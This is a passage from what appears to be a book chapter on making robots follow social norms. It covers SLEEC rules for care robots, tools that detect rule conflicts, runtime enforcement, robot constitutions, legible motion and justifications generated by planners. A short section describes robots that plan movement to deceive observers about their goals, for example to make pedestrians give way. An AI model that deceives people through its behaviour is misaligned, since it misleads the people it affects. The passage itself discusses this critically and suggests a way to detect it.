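At any step, people may have to go back to an earlier one. If they can't get past a step, the project stops. Calinescu and colleagues count that as a good result because it keeps a robot that would violate people's norms out of their homes.

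### From a principle to a rule

Townsend and colleagues work through the case of a robot that helps someone get dressed. The robot's abilities can create a problem or be needed to solve one. For example, a camera used as a motion sensor intrudes on privacy more than an infrared sensor would, and a robot that can tell when someone is unwell also needs a way to call for help.

A robot can't measure autonomy or privacy, so the people writing the rules look for stand-ins.

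| Principle | Measurable stand-in | What the robot uses |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Assent and spoken instructions | Voice recognition |
| Privacy | Whether others can see the user; how the robot handles personal data | Curtain control, voice-only calls to support staff |
| Avoiding harm | Signs of physical or psychological distress | Smart watch, cameras, calls to support staff |

Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that a stand-in captures only part of the principle it represents. For example, someone may say yes because she is afraid of being a nuisance, or no because she is confused after hitting her head. The care robot is meant for people with cognitive impairments, and assent is a particularly rough guide to what they want.

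The first version of a rule is usually too simple. "When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, then it opens them" respects the user's autonomy but could expose her to people in the street. Townsend and colleagues therefore add an exception that if she is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and tells her why. But a refusal might upset her badly, so they add a second exception that if she is highly distressed, the robot opens them anyway. They also mention a possible exception for night-time, when the lights are off and nobody can see in.

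Reasonable people could disagree with the choice made in each clause. An adult may stand undressed at her own window, and a human carer who refused to open the curtains for her would need a good reason. Under the finished rule, the robot opens them if she becomes distressed, but not if she calmly insists. Yet someone with dementia may need the protection most when she is distressed. Townsend and colleagues leave such trade-offs to the people consulted. They stop adding clauses when another one would no longer make anyone more confident in the rule, and don't claim that the result is complete. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) makes a similar point about requirements in general, that behaviour people find obviously reasonable is very hard to write down for a machine.

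### A refusal of help and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for the care robot.

| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | She is occupied: remind her later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | |
| R3 | Someone is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | She does not assent: do not call for 4 minutes |

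The robot can't always obey both R2 and R3, though each looks sensible on its own. (The paper's table of rules sets the ban in R3 at 4 minutes, but its discussion gives 3. The timeline here uses 4.) Suppose a woman cooking pasta falls at 12:00 and says she doesn't want anyone called.

| Time | What happens | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | She falls and refuses help | R3: no call until 12:04 |
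| 12:01 | The smoke alarm sounds | R2: a call by 12:03 |
| 12:03 | The deadline in R2 passes | R3 still forbids the call |
| 12:04 | The ban ends | R2 required a call a minute ago |

The robot has to break one rule or the other, as it would for any alarm between 12:00 and 12:02. If the alarm sounded at 12:02:30, the robot could wait for the ban to end at 12:04 and still call before 12:04:30. With a 3-minute ban, only alarms in the first minute would cause the conflict. A ban of less than 2 minutes would always end before the deadline for an alarm that followed the fall. Calinescu and colleagues shorten the ban to 1 minute.

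Their repair still allows a conflict when the alarm comes before the fall. Suppose the alarm sounds at 12:00, which gives the robot until 12:02 to call. At 12:01:30, before the robot has called, the woman falls and refuses help. The shortened ban then lasts until 12:02:30, half a minute past the deadline. A robot that always calls as soon as it is permitted to would avoid this conflict, but one that uses its full two minutes might not. The ban could also exclude falls that happen while an alarm is sounding.

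R3 also has a worse fault. An unconscious person can't assent, so the rule forbids the robot to call for help when the person urgently needs it. Calinescu and colleagues change the rule so that the ban applies only if the person is responsive. The robot then has to be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise an answer, so its designers have to revisit the list of abilities.

The timing of a refusal also matters. In the logic used in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024), the robot checks a rule's conditions only once, when the rule is triggered. If the woman refused help at 12:00 and changed her mind at 12:01, the original R3 would still forbid a call until 12:04. Neither version requires the robot to ask her again when the ban ends. If she refused and then lost consciousness, the robot would have no duty to call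 unless its software reported her fall again.

### Four kinds of fault

Feng and colleagues sort the faults in a set of rules into four main kinds. The examples below are taken or adapted from the rules for their dressing robot.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some or all situations, the robot can't obey every rule | Open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request; do not open them within 40 minutes of a request |
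| Redundancy | Removing a rule would change nothing | "Open within 30 minutes", when other rules make the robot signal at once and open within 20 minutes of the signal |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something people wanted to prevent | The robot need not open the curtains while the user is undressed, but no rule forbids it |
| Over-restrictiveness | The robot can't do something it is meant to do without breaking a rule | Call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, when people want it to stay for 30 |

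A redundant rule does no harm by itself, but it gives people more to review. It can also mislead them later, because it would no longer be redundant if someone changed the 20 minutes in the table to 40.

SLEEC-TK is one of two tools that search for these faults. It compares rules in pairs to detect conflicts and redundancies. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti, 2025) describes the method behind it and applies it to a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress. The method translates each rule into a process algebra, a notation for systems that react to events over time, and a program then explores what the rules allow.

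The other tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, checks the whole set of rules together and looks for all four kinds of fault. Feng and colleagues translate the rules into logic and use a solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, to look for possible timelines of events. To test whether a rule can ever apply without a conflict, they search for a timeline in which something triggers it and the robot obeys every rule. If the solver proves that no such timeline exists, the tool uses the proof to highlight the clauses responsible, in the lawyer's or nurse's original wording. To test for insufficiency, they search for a timeline in which the robot obeys every rule but the unwanted event still happens. Any timeline the solver finds here is a specific example of how the rules could fail.

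Checking the whole set matters because three rules can conflict even when no two of them do. Suppose another rule required the robot to stay for 30 minutes after a fall. The robot could obey this rule and the rule about leaving if it didn't call support, and it could obey the rule about calling together with either of the other two. But it couldn't obey all three, because it would have to call by the tenth minute and so leave by the twenty-fifth.

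Feng and colleagues tried their tool on nine systems, including the care robot, a drone that detects tree diseases and a factory robot. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules, then met to review and agree on them by hand. The rules still contained 62 faults, about one for every four rules. The number of possible combinations makes this less surprising, since the care robot's 39 rules alone make 741 pairs.

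The eight were also among the paper's authors, although they stayed separate from the tool's developers. People with no stake in the method might write rules with more or fewer faults. The tool can miss conflicts in which no other rule directly blocks a response, and it can test for insufficiency and over-restrictiveness only against dangers and purposes that people have listed. For example, if nobody has specified that the robot should stay with a person who has fallen, a solver won't detect the omission.

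Delivery robots could easily have a conflict of this kind. A company might write one rule that a robot must stay still for 10 seconds when a person comes within a metre, and another that it must clear the way within 5 seconds when it leaves someone less than 0.9 metres to pass. Both rules apply when a wheelchair user comes up to a robot that is blocking the pavement. A checker would find the conflict before the robot left the depot, but people would still have to decide which rule should take priority. Here they would probably let the robot move slowly away from the wheelchair user, because she can't get past while it stands still.

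Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, try to make that decision easier by starting from values. They record each value as a goal, alongside the goals for what the system has to do, and derive SLEEC rules from these goals. When two rules clash, people can negotiate over the goals behind them while the system is still being designed. They demonstrated this approach on a network of medical sensors worn on the body.

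### Making the robot obey

Calinescu and colleagues build the finished rules into a robot in two ways. They train it on data that labels situations as complying with the rules or breaking them, and they add separate software, called a guardrail, that monitors its decisions and blocks those that break a rule. Engineers can also check the robot's design before they build it. One design for the care robot let it finish its current task before dealing with an emergency. The checking tool found a possible timeline in which the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients. In that timeline, the robot dropped the task after three minutes and called for help after five, a minute too late.

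This kind of check works only if the robot detects the fall. If its camera misses the woman on the floor, nothing triggers R3, and the robot can do nothing without breaking the rule. The Waymo car that couldn't see a school bus's flashing lights raised the same problem.

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes software that applies the rules while the robot is running. The example is a humanoid robot that supports diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre, with nine rules on exercise, meals and privacy. One part turns sensor readings into the conditions the rules mention, so a room at 26°C or more counts as "too warm". Another part works out what the rules require. A third turns those requirements into tasks, which replace whatever the robot had planned to do.

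The team ran 750 tests on a small wheeled robot, simulating randomly chosen conditions while a nearby workstation applied the rules. The software chose the expected response every time. After conditions changed, the robot received its instruction in 76 milliseconds on average and 104 at most, which is negligible next to a deadline of 2 minutes. A delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres a second would cover about 11 centimetres in 76 milliseconds, so a slower system of rules can supplement its emergency braking but shouldn't replace it.

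The time to evaluate the rules grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Evaluating 40 rules of two clauses each took about 15 milliseconds. In tests with up to 1,200 clauses, about half the rule sets took less than 300 milliseconds. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for rule sets of the size people have written so far.

The perfect score means less than it seems to, because the team worked out the expected responses from the same reading of the rules that they had programmed. One rule shows why the reading matters. When a patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute, with three exceptions:

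- unless he did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it encourages him;
- unless it has already encouraged him, in which case it asks how he wants to go on;
- unless the exercises have given him physical problems, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

In De Sanctis and colleagues' software, each exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply, so a patient who finishes every repetition and then feels unwell gets the next exercise. De Sanctis and colleagues intended this order to prevent needless interruptions, and say that severe problems belong in the robot's main programming, outside the SLEEC rules. In Calinescu and colleagues' description of the form, the outermost condition that holds decides what the robot does, which would bring the nurse at once. A physiotherapist who read the rule would probably expect that too. Plain wording helps people to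 check a rule only if they read "unless" the same way the software applies it.

De Sanctis and colleagues also demonstrated this one rule on a real humanoid robot. That prototype did not implement time limits, so it could not have reproduced the conflict between the fall and the smoke alarm, which depends entirely on timing.

### Norms in plain language

SLEEC rules cover only situations that someone foresaw. An alternative is to give a robot's language model a list of norms in ordinary sentences and have it apply them to each case. In January 2024 Google DeepMind presented AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposes tasks for a fleet of robots and then screens them against a "robot constitution". The constitution begins with rules modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, such as not injuring a human being. It also contains practical rules, such as not attempting tasks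 that involve people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The system also had safeguards outside the constitution. The robots stopped if the force on their joints grew too large, and a human supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight.

Google DeepMind's researchers then looked for a way to measure whether such constitutions work. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a collection of questions about whether an action is desirable or safe, based on situations generated from hospital injury records and pictures of real scenes. The researchers also had a model write constitutions from such examples and amend its own rules to make them more nuanced, much as Townsend and colleagues add "unless" clauses. Answers given under the best generated constitution agreed with people's judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than answers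 given with no constitution or with one written by people. In September 2025 the company released an expanded version of the benchmark, with more rare cases and video.

A score of 84.3% means disagreement in nearly one case in six. The score doesn't show how often a robot would act wrongly in daily use, because the benchmark concentrates on hazards and most of a robot's day contains none. Like the surveys on crash dilemmas, the benchmark also records only what people think is right.

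The care robot shows the strengths of each approach. Suppose its constitution said "respect a person's refusal of help" and "call for help if there is a fire". These sentences clash just as R2 and R3 do, but almost anyone would put the fire first, and a capable language model probably would too. It might also handle a gas leak, which none of the three rules mentions. But nobody can prove that it will call within two minutes, or that it will make the same choice if the sentences are reordered. A solver can prove such things about formal rules, as long as the sensors report the alarm.

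A company could combine the two approaches by writing SLEEC rules for the few things a robot must always or never do, and using a constitution for everything else. The rules would then constrain the language model, much as De Sanctis and colleagues' software overrides the robot's own plans.

### Whose norms are they?

In either approach, the people who choose the norms are often not those who will live with the robot. Calinescu and colleagues did fairly well here, since potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to define what the care robot should do. De Sanctis and colleagues checked their rules for the diabetes patients by interviewing four academics, all of whom worked in fields related to computer science and had published on SLEEC methods.

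One of those rules covers a patient who asks for food outside mealtimes. The robot explains why he can't eat now, unless his glucose is low, in which case it gives him an approved snack and informs the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues mark the refusal in their table as supporting his health but counting against his dignity and autonomy. They deserve credit for showing this conflict openly, but the patient may have his own view of how much dignity he would give up for his diet, which four computer scientists can't provide for him.

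Even experts from similar backgrounds disagreed about why the robot should follow a rule. When a patient hasn't consented to share his medical data, the robot withholds it. Two of the four experts saw this as protecting his autonomy, while another thought it simply met a legal requirement. The team adopted the legal view. This choice affects the reason the robot could give for withholding the data, but not whether it withholds it.

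Social expectations also vary by culture. Townsend and colleagues suggest that a robot should address people by their preferred title, such as "Professor" or "Rabbi", and help them put on religious clothing. One of their sample rules selects a garment according to the user's gender and "cultural dress-preference type", unless the user advises otherwise. If the user doesn't speak up, the robot would act on a guess about what members of their culture wear, when it could have asked. Calinescu and colleagues regard adapting to individuals after deployment as an unsolved problem. De Sanctis and colleagues can replace rules without changing the rest of the robot's software, but a new rule can bring back an old conflict, so someone would have to rerun the checks.

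Consultation helps less when the existing norm is unfair. Suppose a town plans to have a robot patrol its public park at night. It posts a survey to residents' homes, and 80% of the 1,000 who reply say that nobody should sleep on the benches. The town therefore writes a rule that when the robot finds someone asleep on a bench after 10 p.m., it asks them to leave within a minute, unless they seem ill, in which case it calls for help. The rule conflicts with nothing and passes every check. But the eight people who regularly sleep in the park never received the survey because they have no address.

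Using a robot would also change the norm's practical effect. A warden who walks through the park once a night wakes each person sleeping there once, but a robot that comes round every half-hour from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. could wake them 16 times.

The town could defend its rule on the grounds that other people want to use the benches and councils often make rules for parks. A robot that follows a written rule might even be fairer than a warden who wakes men in dirty coats but lets a man in a suit doze. But only some of these men have a bed to go to. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* includes the tyranny of the majority, and a survey can't solve this problem because it measures the majority's opinion.

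Townsend and colleagues don't expect consultation to settle every such dispute. They think it gives the resulting rules legitimacy but may also expose deeper disagreements, some of which people will have to live with. In those cases they want a policy for how to proceed. The town could, for example, let the robot report broken glass and call for help when someone is ill, but leave the decision to wake anybody to an official who has to answer for it.

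It could also note which person each principle applies to, as one of De Sanctis and colleagues' experts suggested. Under the bench rule, daytime visitors would benefit, while eight people whom nobody had consulted would lose dignity and sleep. Those eight would have views on the rule itself, not just its wording. But when one of them hears the robot coming up the path at two in the morning, he first needs to know whether it is heading for him or just going past.

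## Making movement and signals show what the robot intends

The man on the bench, like most people who meet a robot, can judge what it intends only from its movement. If a delivery robot travelling at 1.5 metres a second and a pedestrian walking at 1.4 are heading towards each other from six metres apart, they will meet in about two seconds. A ten-word sentence takes about four seconds to say, so a spoken explanation would come too late to settle who passes on which side. Pedestrians coordinate with each other through gaze, the direction they face and small changes of course (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026, *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*). Robots lack these signals, and people who can't interpret a robot's movement may hesitate or give way unnecessarily.

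### Legible and predictable movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separates two properties that engineers had tended to treat as one. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer can infer a robot's goal from its motion. Predictability is how well the motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. A longer paper, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), illustrates the difference with the neat handwriting people use when writing for others, which is legible but which we would not usually expect to find in a diary.

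The model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. A cost function defines what counts as efficient, and the simplest choice is the length of the path. The observer then estimates the goal like this:

1. For each possible goal, add the length of the path so far to the shortest distance from there to the goal.
2. Subtract the shortest distance from the start to that goal. The result is the detour that the robot has made if this is where it is going.
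3. Give each goal a weight of e^(−detour), multiplied by how likely the goal seemed beforehand.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot in the park means to go past the man. The path continues past his bench at a point 4 metres ahead of the robot and 1 metre to its left. He is lying 4 metres ahead of the robot and 1 metre to its right. At first he thinks the robot is equally likely to be heading for that point or for him.

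If the robot drives 2 metres straight towards the left-hand point, it has made no detour if it is passing and a detour of 0.42 metres if it is coming for him. The weights are 1 and 0.66, so the probability that it is passing is 1/1.66, or 0.60. If it drives those 2 metres at 45 degrees to the left instead, the detours are 0.50 and 1.41 metres and the weights are 0.609 and 0.243, so the probability rises to 0.71. This lengthens the whole path by about 12%, from 4.12 to 4.62 metres.

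The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal over the path, with more weight on the early part. The last row of the table approximates it from three readings, weighted 3, 2 and 1.

| Distance travelled | Straight path | Path that starts at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 2 m | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 3 m | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Weighted average | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The straight path is more predictable because it is the shortest, but the bent path is more legible because the man is as sure of what the robot intends after 1 metre of it as he would be after 2 metres of the straight one.

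But he may not start out neutral. If the robot has woken him on four of its last five rounds, he might start with a 0.2 probability that it will pass. After 2 metres, the straight path raises this to 0.27 and the bent one to 0.39. Either way, he would still reasonably expect it to wake him.

### When exaggeration confuses people

When a robot bends its path away from one goal, the path can point towards another. Suppose somebody else is asleep on a second bench, 4 metres ahead of the robot and 3 metres to its left.

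| Possible goal | After 2 m on the straight path | After 2 m at 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Passing between the benches (true) | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| First sleeper, on the right | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Second sleeper, on the left | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The first man can relax sooner, but the robot now appears to be heading for the second. Dragan and Srinivasa found the same problem with three goals arranged in a row. The most legible path to the middle goal is the predictable one, because any exaggeration makes the robot appear to be heading for a neighbouring goal.

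Too much exaggeration also confuses people when there are only two goals. Dragan and Srinivasa used a cost based on squared speed, with which the legibility score keeps rising however far the path bends. In their model, the robot must be heading for one of the listed goals, but a real observer may decide that it is broken or going somewhere else. They therefore capped the path's cost and called the set of paths below the cap a "trust region", within which they trust the model.

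To find where to cap the exaggeration of a path, researchers showed people slow videos of a dot moving towards one of two goals and asked them to stop the video when they knew which. They tested seven caps and kept 297 responses. Legibility rose until the cap reached 40 and then levelled off, without the significant fall the researchers had expected at 320. Many viewers of the most exaggerated path had guessed almost at once, before it became strange. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those shown the path with a cap of 320 were less confident than those shown the path with a cap of 40, and more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal.

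Pavements are often too narrow for an exaggerated path. The 45-degree path takes the robot 1.4 metres to the left, but a robot 0.6 metres wide in the middle of a 1.8-metre pavement can move only 0.6 metres before it reaches the edge. When the cost function includes obstacles, the legibility score can also push the path closer to them than people expect, so the planner needs a separate limit on how close the robot may come to anyone.

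### The first experiment and later comparisons

The original experiment tested whether legibility and predictability are different properties of movement. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two nearby objects. One group imagined the movement they expected, then rated how well the video matched it. Another group stopped the video when they thought they knew the goal, and earlier correct guesses scored higher.

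Legible paths scored 6.75 on average, compared with 5.73 for predictable paths and about 2.5 expected from random guessing. People also rated the predictable paths as closer to what they had expected than the legible ones, by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each explaining about 2% of the variation.

The predictability result did not hold for HERB, the only real robot of the three. Viewers expected its legible reach at least as much as its direct one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was too big to go straight in without knocking over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The calculation in the park example therefore depends on a guess about what the man considers efficient for a robot.

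Later researchers proposed other scores. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, compared ten of them on the same movements. They filmed a robot arm making eight different reaches towards three objects, showed 640 people the first quarter, half and three-quarters of a reach and then all of it, and recorded how often they guessed the right object. Most of the scores correlated moderately with people's guesses, at around 0.5. The best one used people's guesses as an input, so computing it takes as much work as asking them. Some scores correlated negatively because they penalised long paths, although people guess better the more of a path they have seen.

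In a second test, with 102 people and a simulated arm, Dragan's score wrongly rated the straighter of two paths as more legible. The test used only those two paths, so the result depends on a single comparison. The researchers also kept each method's original settings, and tuning them might have helped.

Showing what a robot intends is even harder in crowded scenes. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, had 40 people guess which object a real robot arm was reaching for, first among five objects in a row and then among 20 scattered ones. They compared an established planner with their own, in which the target attracts the arm and every other object repels it. With five objects the two did about equally well, but with 20 the new planner was significantly more legible. A method that works well on a tidy table may therefore do worse in a crowded setting such as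 a busy pavement.

### Which side will it take?

In most of these studies, people sat and watched, and the robot's goal was an object or a place. But pedestrians are moving too, and they usually care more about how a robot will get past them than where it is going.

Goyal and colleagues tested this in a hallway 2 metres wide. Each of 45 people completed five trials, walking back and forth while a robot came the other way. The robot used a different planner in each trial. Participants rated the robot's competence and their own discomfort on nine-point scales.

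| What the robot tried to make clear | Competence | Discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| Which end of the hallway it was going to | 4.62 | 3.09 |
| Nothing (ordinary planner) | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| A passing side fixed at random beforehand | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| The passing side that the person seemed less likely to take | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Whichever passing side was already emerging | 5.75 | 2.52 |

The two planners that adapted to the person scored significantly higher for competence than the other three. People also changed speed less abruptly with any of the planners that signalled a side than with either of the other two. The robot that signalled its destination did worst. It could go only to the far end of the hallway, so everyone already knew what it was signalling. Participants complained that it ignored their location and took the path they were on.

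These results don't show that people understood the adaptive robots better. Participants' ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot was going did not differ significantly between planners. An adaptive robot also moves out of the way, and one participant praised it for "giving me space", so participants may have rated it higher partly for its courtesy. The robot with a randomly fixed side is a better test of signalling alone. People moved more smoothly around it than around the robot with the ordinary planner, but it did not seem more competent to them. The participants were 22 years old on average and fairly familiar with robots, and the robot moved at 0.33 metres a second, about a quarter of walking pace.

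Goyal and colleagues also model distraction by dividing every cost by a number that grows as attention falls. If the man on the bench is half asleep and his number is 3, the probability after 2 metres drops from 0.60 to 0.53 on the straight path and from 0.71 to 0.58 on the bent one. In a second study, with another 45 people, legible movement still helped distracted walkers to move smoothly, though their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

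Destinations matter more in a restaurant, where a robot could be bringing food to any of several tables. In *Legibot*, Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024) have the robot predict the path people would expect it to take to each customer, then choose one that resembles the path to the right customer and differs from the others. They showed 132 people videos of a simulated robot and asked whom it was approaching. On a scale from 0 to 1 that favours early correct answers, the average score was probably 0.75 to 0.85 for the new planner and 0.5 to 0.6 for the ordinary one. The new planner did better only in the first half of the journey. The researchers warn that choosing a path unlike all the wrong ones can make the robot zigzag.

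A car in a lane can't change its path much, so it has to show its intentions mainly through its speed. In an invented example, a car doing 30 km/h is 35 metres from a crossing where it will stop for a pedestrian. It could brake gently at once, or keep its speed and brake hard over the last 12 metres. If it brakes at once, it will have slowed to about 23 km/h after two seconds. If it brakes late, it will still be doing 30 at that point and will look just like a car that won't stop. Braking early adds almost three seconds to the time it takes to stop, but the pedestrian may start to cross sooner.

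A robot can be legible but still inconsiderate. If it drives straight down the middle of the pavement, everyone can tell where it is going, but they have to get out of its way. Goyal and colleagues therefore also measure the robot's share of the work of avoiding collisions.

### Several observers, and robots that hide their goals

The same movement looks different from different places. In the simulated test by Wallkotter and colleagues, the viewing angle changed how often people guessed an arm's goal, but most of the ten scores did not account for the angle. Someone in front of the park robot would see it swing to the left, while someone at its side would mostly see it slow down.

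Amirian and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a person has a 120-degree field of view. Their planner ignores any part of the path outside that view and favours routes that stay inside it. This works for one customer, but they mention research in which a path tailored to one observer could leave the others worse off. The two sleepers have the same problem. In a crowd, where any swerve takes the robot towards somebody, slowing down early is probably a better signal because it reassures people on every side.

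A robot that can predict what people will infer can also mislead them. Dragan's *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (2015) reports that legible and predictable movement improved performance, trust and comfort when people worked with a robot, and also extends the mathematics to deception. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati's *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes how a system can make its behaviour clear to one observer while obscuring it from another. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes how to plan both legible and illegible movement for several observers.

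Hiding a robot's goal may be justified when it is carrying cash past a thief. But a town could also use misleading movement to make each person sleeping in a park think the robot is coming for them, or a delivery company could make its robots move as if they won't swerve so that pedestrians give way. A regulator could detect this by comparing the robot's logged goal with the goal its movement suggested.

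### Lights, screens and sounds

A stopped robot can't show its intent through its path, but a light or screen could have shown the man behind the delivery robot that it was waiting. Such signals could also help the robot whose true goal lies between two others, where bending the path makes the goal less clear. Amirian and colleagues point to experiments with projected arrows, flashing lights and sounds, but caution that these may not suit every robot or setting.

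The drawback of such signals is that people have to learn what they mean. Anyone can see that a robot is slowing down, but a blue light on it has to be explained. Two of the people who walked past the robot stuck at a puddle thought its waving flag was a greeting.

A message in plain words avoids that problem but can still mislead. Suppose a car's screen shows "I see you" whenever its software detects a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, it detects 990 people and stops for 900 of them. The other 90 also see a true message, but the car is about to drive on. If they take the message to mean "it is safe to cross", they may step into the road. The delivery robot could mislead people in the same way, because with a long enough delay it would have driven towards a wheelchair user it had already detected.

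A better message would describe what the car is doing. The screen could show "Stopping" only once the car is braking and its planned path ends before the crossing. Even then, the road may not be safe, because a driver in the next lane may not stop, so the screen shouldn't show an instruction to walk. "I see you" is also unclear when two people are waiting, because both can read it even if the car has detected only one of them.

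A marker lamp that shows only that a car is driving itself is less risky, because it doesn't indicate what the car will do in the next few seconds. It could stop a pedestrian from relying on a nod from the person in the driver's seat, who may not be in control, but it doesn't help her decide whether to cross.

People need to learn a car's indicators only once, because every car uses them the same way. Robots have no such settled conventions. If one company's robots flash amber while waiting and another's flash amber before moving off, a pedestrian who has learned the first signal may step in front of the second robot. Practice alone may not solve this. In preliminary work, Dragan and Srinivasa found that people could get used to a robot's way of moving, but they adapted much less well when the movement was unnatural.

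A town could grant permits only to robots that use a few common signals, such as one light for waiting and another for being about to move. The robots would also need sounds for people who can't see the lights. Neither would have helped Girma, the deafblind lawyer whose guide dog came face to face with a robot. For her, the robot would have to keep its distance and leave a clear way past.

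## Producing reasons that are true

A light can show passers-by that a robot is waiting, but not why. To give a true reason, the robot's software has to put into words something that affected the robot's decision. This is easiest when programmers have written the robot's reasons as separate items that the software can look up.

### Looking up the reason

Belief-desire-intention agents are programs of this kind. Such an agent has beliefs, desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is now pursuing and its plans for reaching them). In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues built a system that answers questions about agents written in Gwendolen, a programming language for such agents. A Gwendolen plan consists of a triggering event, a condition and a series of steps. One of the delivery robot's plans might be that when it reaches a narrow gap, if it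 believes someone is coming through, it stops and waits.

While the agent runs, the system records every change to its beliefs, goals and intentions, which slows it down much less than saving its complete state at each step would. To answer a question, the system works backwards through the record:

1. The robot performed an action because it had selected a plan that contained the action.
2. It selected the plan because the triggering event had happened and the plan's condition matched its beliefs.
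3. It held a belief because its sensors reported it, an earlier plan added it, or the programmer supplied it at the start.
4. A dictionary puts each item into English, so that "state(X)" becomes "the robot is in state X".

The delivery robot could therefore answer that it stopped because it had reached a narrow gap and believed someone was coming through. The system ends its first answer there, and anyone who wants more can ask why the robot believed that.

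The answer is true even if the robot mistook a wheelie bin for a wheelchair, because the mistaken belief caused the stop. "Someone is coming through" would be false in that case, so the robot should say what it detected.

When Koeman and colleagues showed sample explanations from an oil-rig inspection drone to its developers, the developers thought operators would find them useful. But the system is a prototype and can't yet answer why-not questions. It can report that waiting was part of the plan, but it doesn't compare waiting with anything else.

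### Answering by planning again

A planner can make that comparison because it can score any course of action. Suppose the repaired delivery robot can now wait at the side of the pavement, where the woman in the wheelchair has room to get past. In a simplified version of its score, waiting gets a penalty of 4 for the delay, reversing into the driveway gets 7 for a longer delay, and passing through the gap gets 10 for blocking a wheelchair user, so the robot chooses to wait because that has the lowest penalty.

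In *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions*, Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues describe how a planner whose rules are written in temporal logic can explain such a choice. In their example, the shopping robot that must not shoplift can afford either a pair of glasses or a watch, and it buys the glasses. When someone asks why a statement about the robot's behaviour is true, the software follows three steps.

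1. It checks whether the statement is true. If someone asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. It checks whether the statement could have been false. If someone asks why it didn't buy everything, it replies that this was impossible.
3. If the statement could have been false, it finds the best plan that would have made it false and compares that plan with what the robot did.

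If someone asks why the robot didn't leave with both items, the third step finds that the robot would have had to steal one, which breaks a more important rule. If someone asks why it bought the glasses, the same step finds that buying the watch would have been just as good, and the robot says so. A system designed only to sound sensible might have made up a preference for the glasses.

When someone asks the delivery robot "Why did you wait?", the planner looks for the best plan without waiting. That plan is to reverse, at a cost of 7, so the robot would answer that reversing takes longer. If the man behind it asks why it didn't drive on, the planner compares waiting with passing and finds that passing would have blocked the woman. Arnold and colleagues describe the same procedure and suggest that people could keep asking about other alternatives until the answers satisfy them.

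The software also has to put rules into English. In logical form, the ban on shoplifting reads roughly as "for each object, always not (leave, and holding it, and not bought it)". Kasenberg and colleagues convert it like this:

1. Move the first "not" to the front, so that the rule denies that the robot ever leaves with such an object.
2. Choose a main verb, preferably one of the robot's actions. Here it is "leave the store".
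3. Attach the other conditions with "while" and "which".
4. Replace the logical variable with "anything" and put the "not" back.
5. Fit the clause into a template, such as "I must".

The result is "I must not leave the store while holding anything which I have not bought". In an online test with 89 people, participants found such answers easier to understand than the same content in raw logic. But the method handles only rules built around a single "always" or "eventually", so it cannot handle the rule on stopped school buses, which needs "until".

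The robot makes these comparisons after it has acted, but they are still true explanations because the planner uses the same rules and method that produced the original plan. This depends on the strong assumption that the planner can predict exactly what each action will do and has all the relevant information. The delivery robot, however, has only a 0.91 probability that a wheelchair user is coming. Arnold and colleagues leave open how a robot should explain a choice based on probabilities.

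Planning again also takes computing time. For each rule, the planner keeps a record of whether the robot has broken it, and it combines these records with its model of the world. Ten rules with two states each can multiply the number of situations the planner must consider by up to 1,024.

People can also change the robot's rules by talking to it. In Arnold and colleagues' examples, someone tells the robot that it must not leave the store, and the robot agrees and adds the rule. It drops the rule just as readily when the same person says it may leave. A shoplifter could exploit this, so a robot that accepts instructions also needs grounds for refusing them.

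### Grounds for refusing

Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams (2022), in *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications*, have a robot check each instruction in four stages:

1. Does the speaker have the authority to give it?
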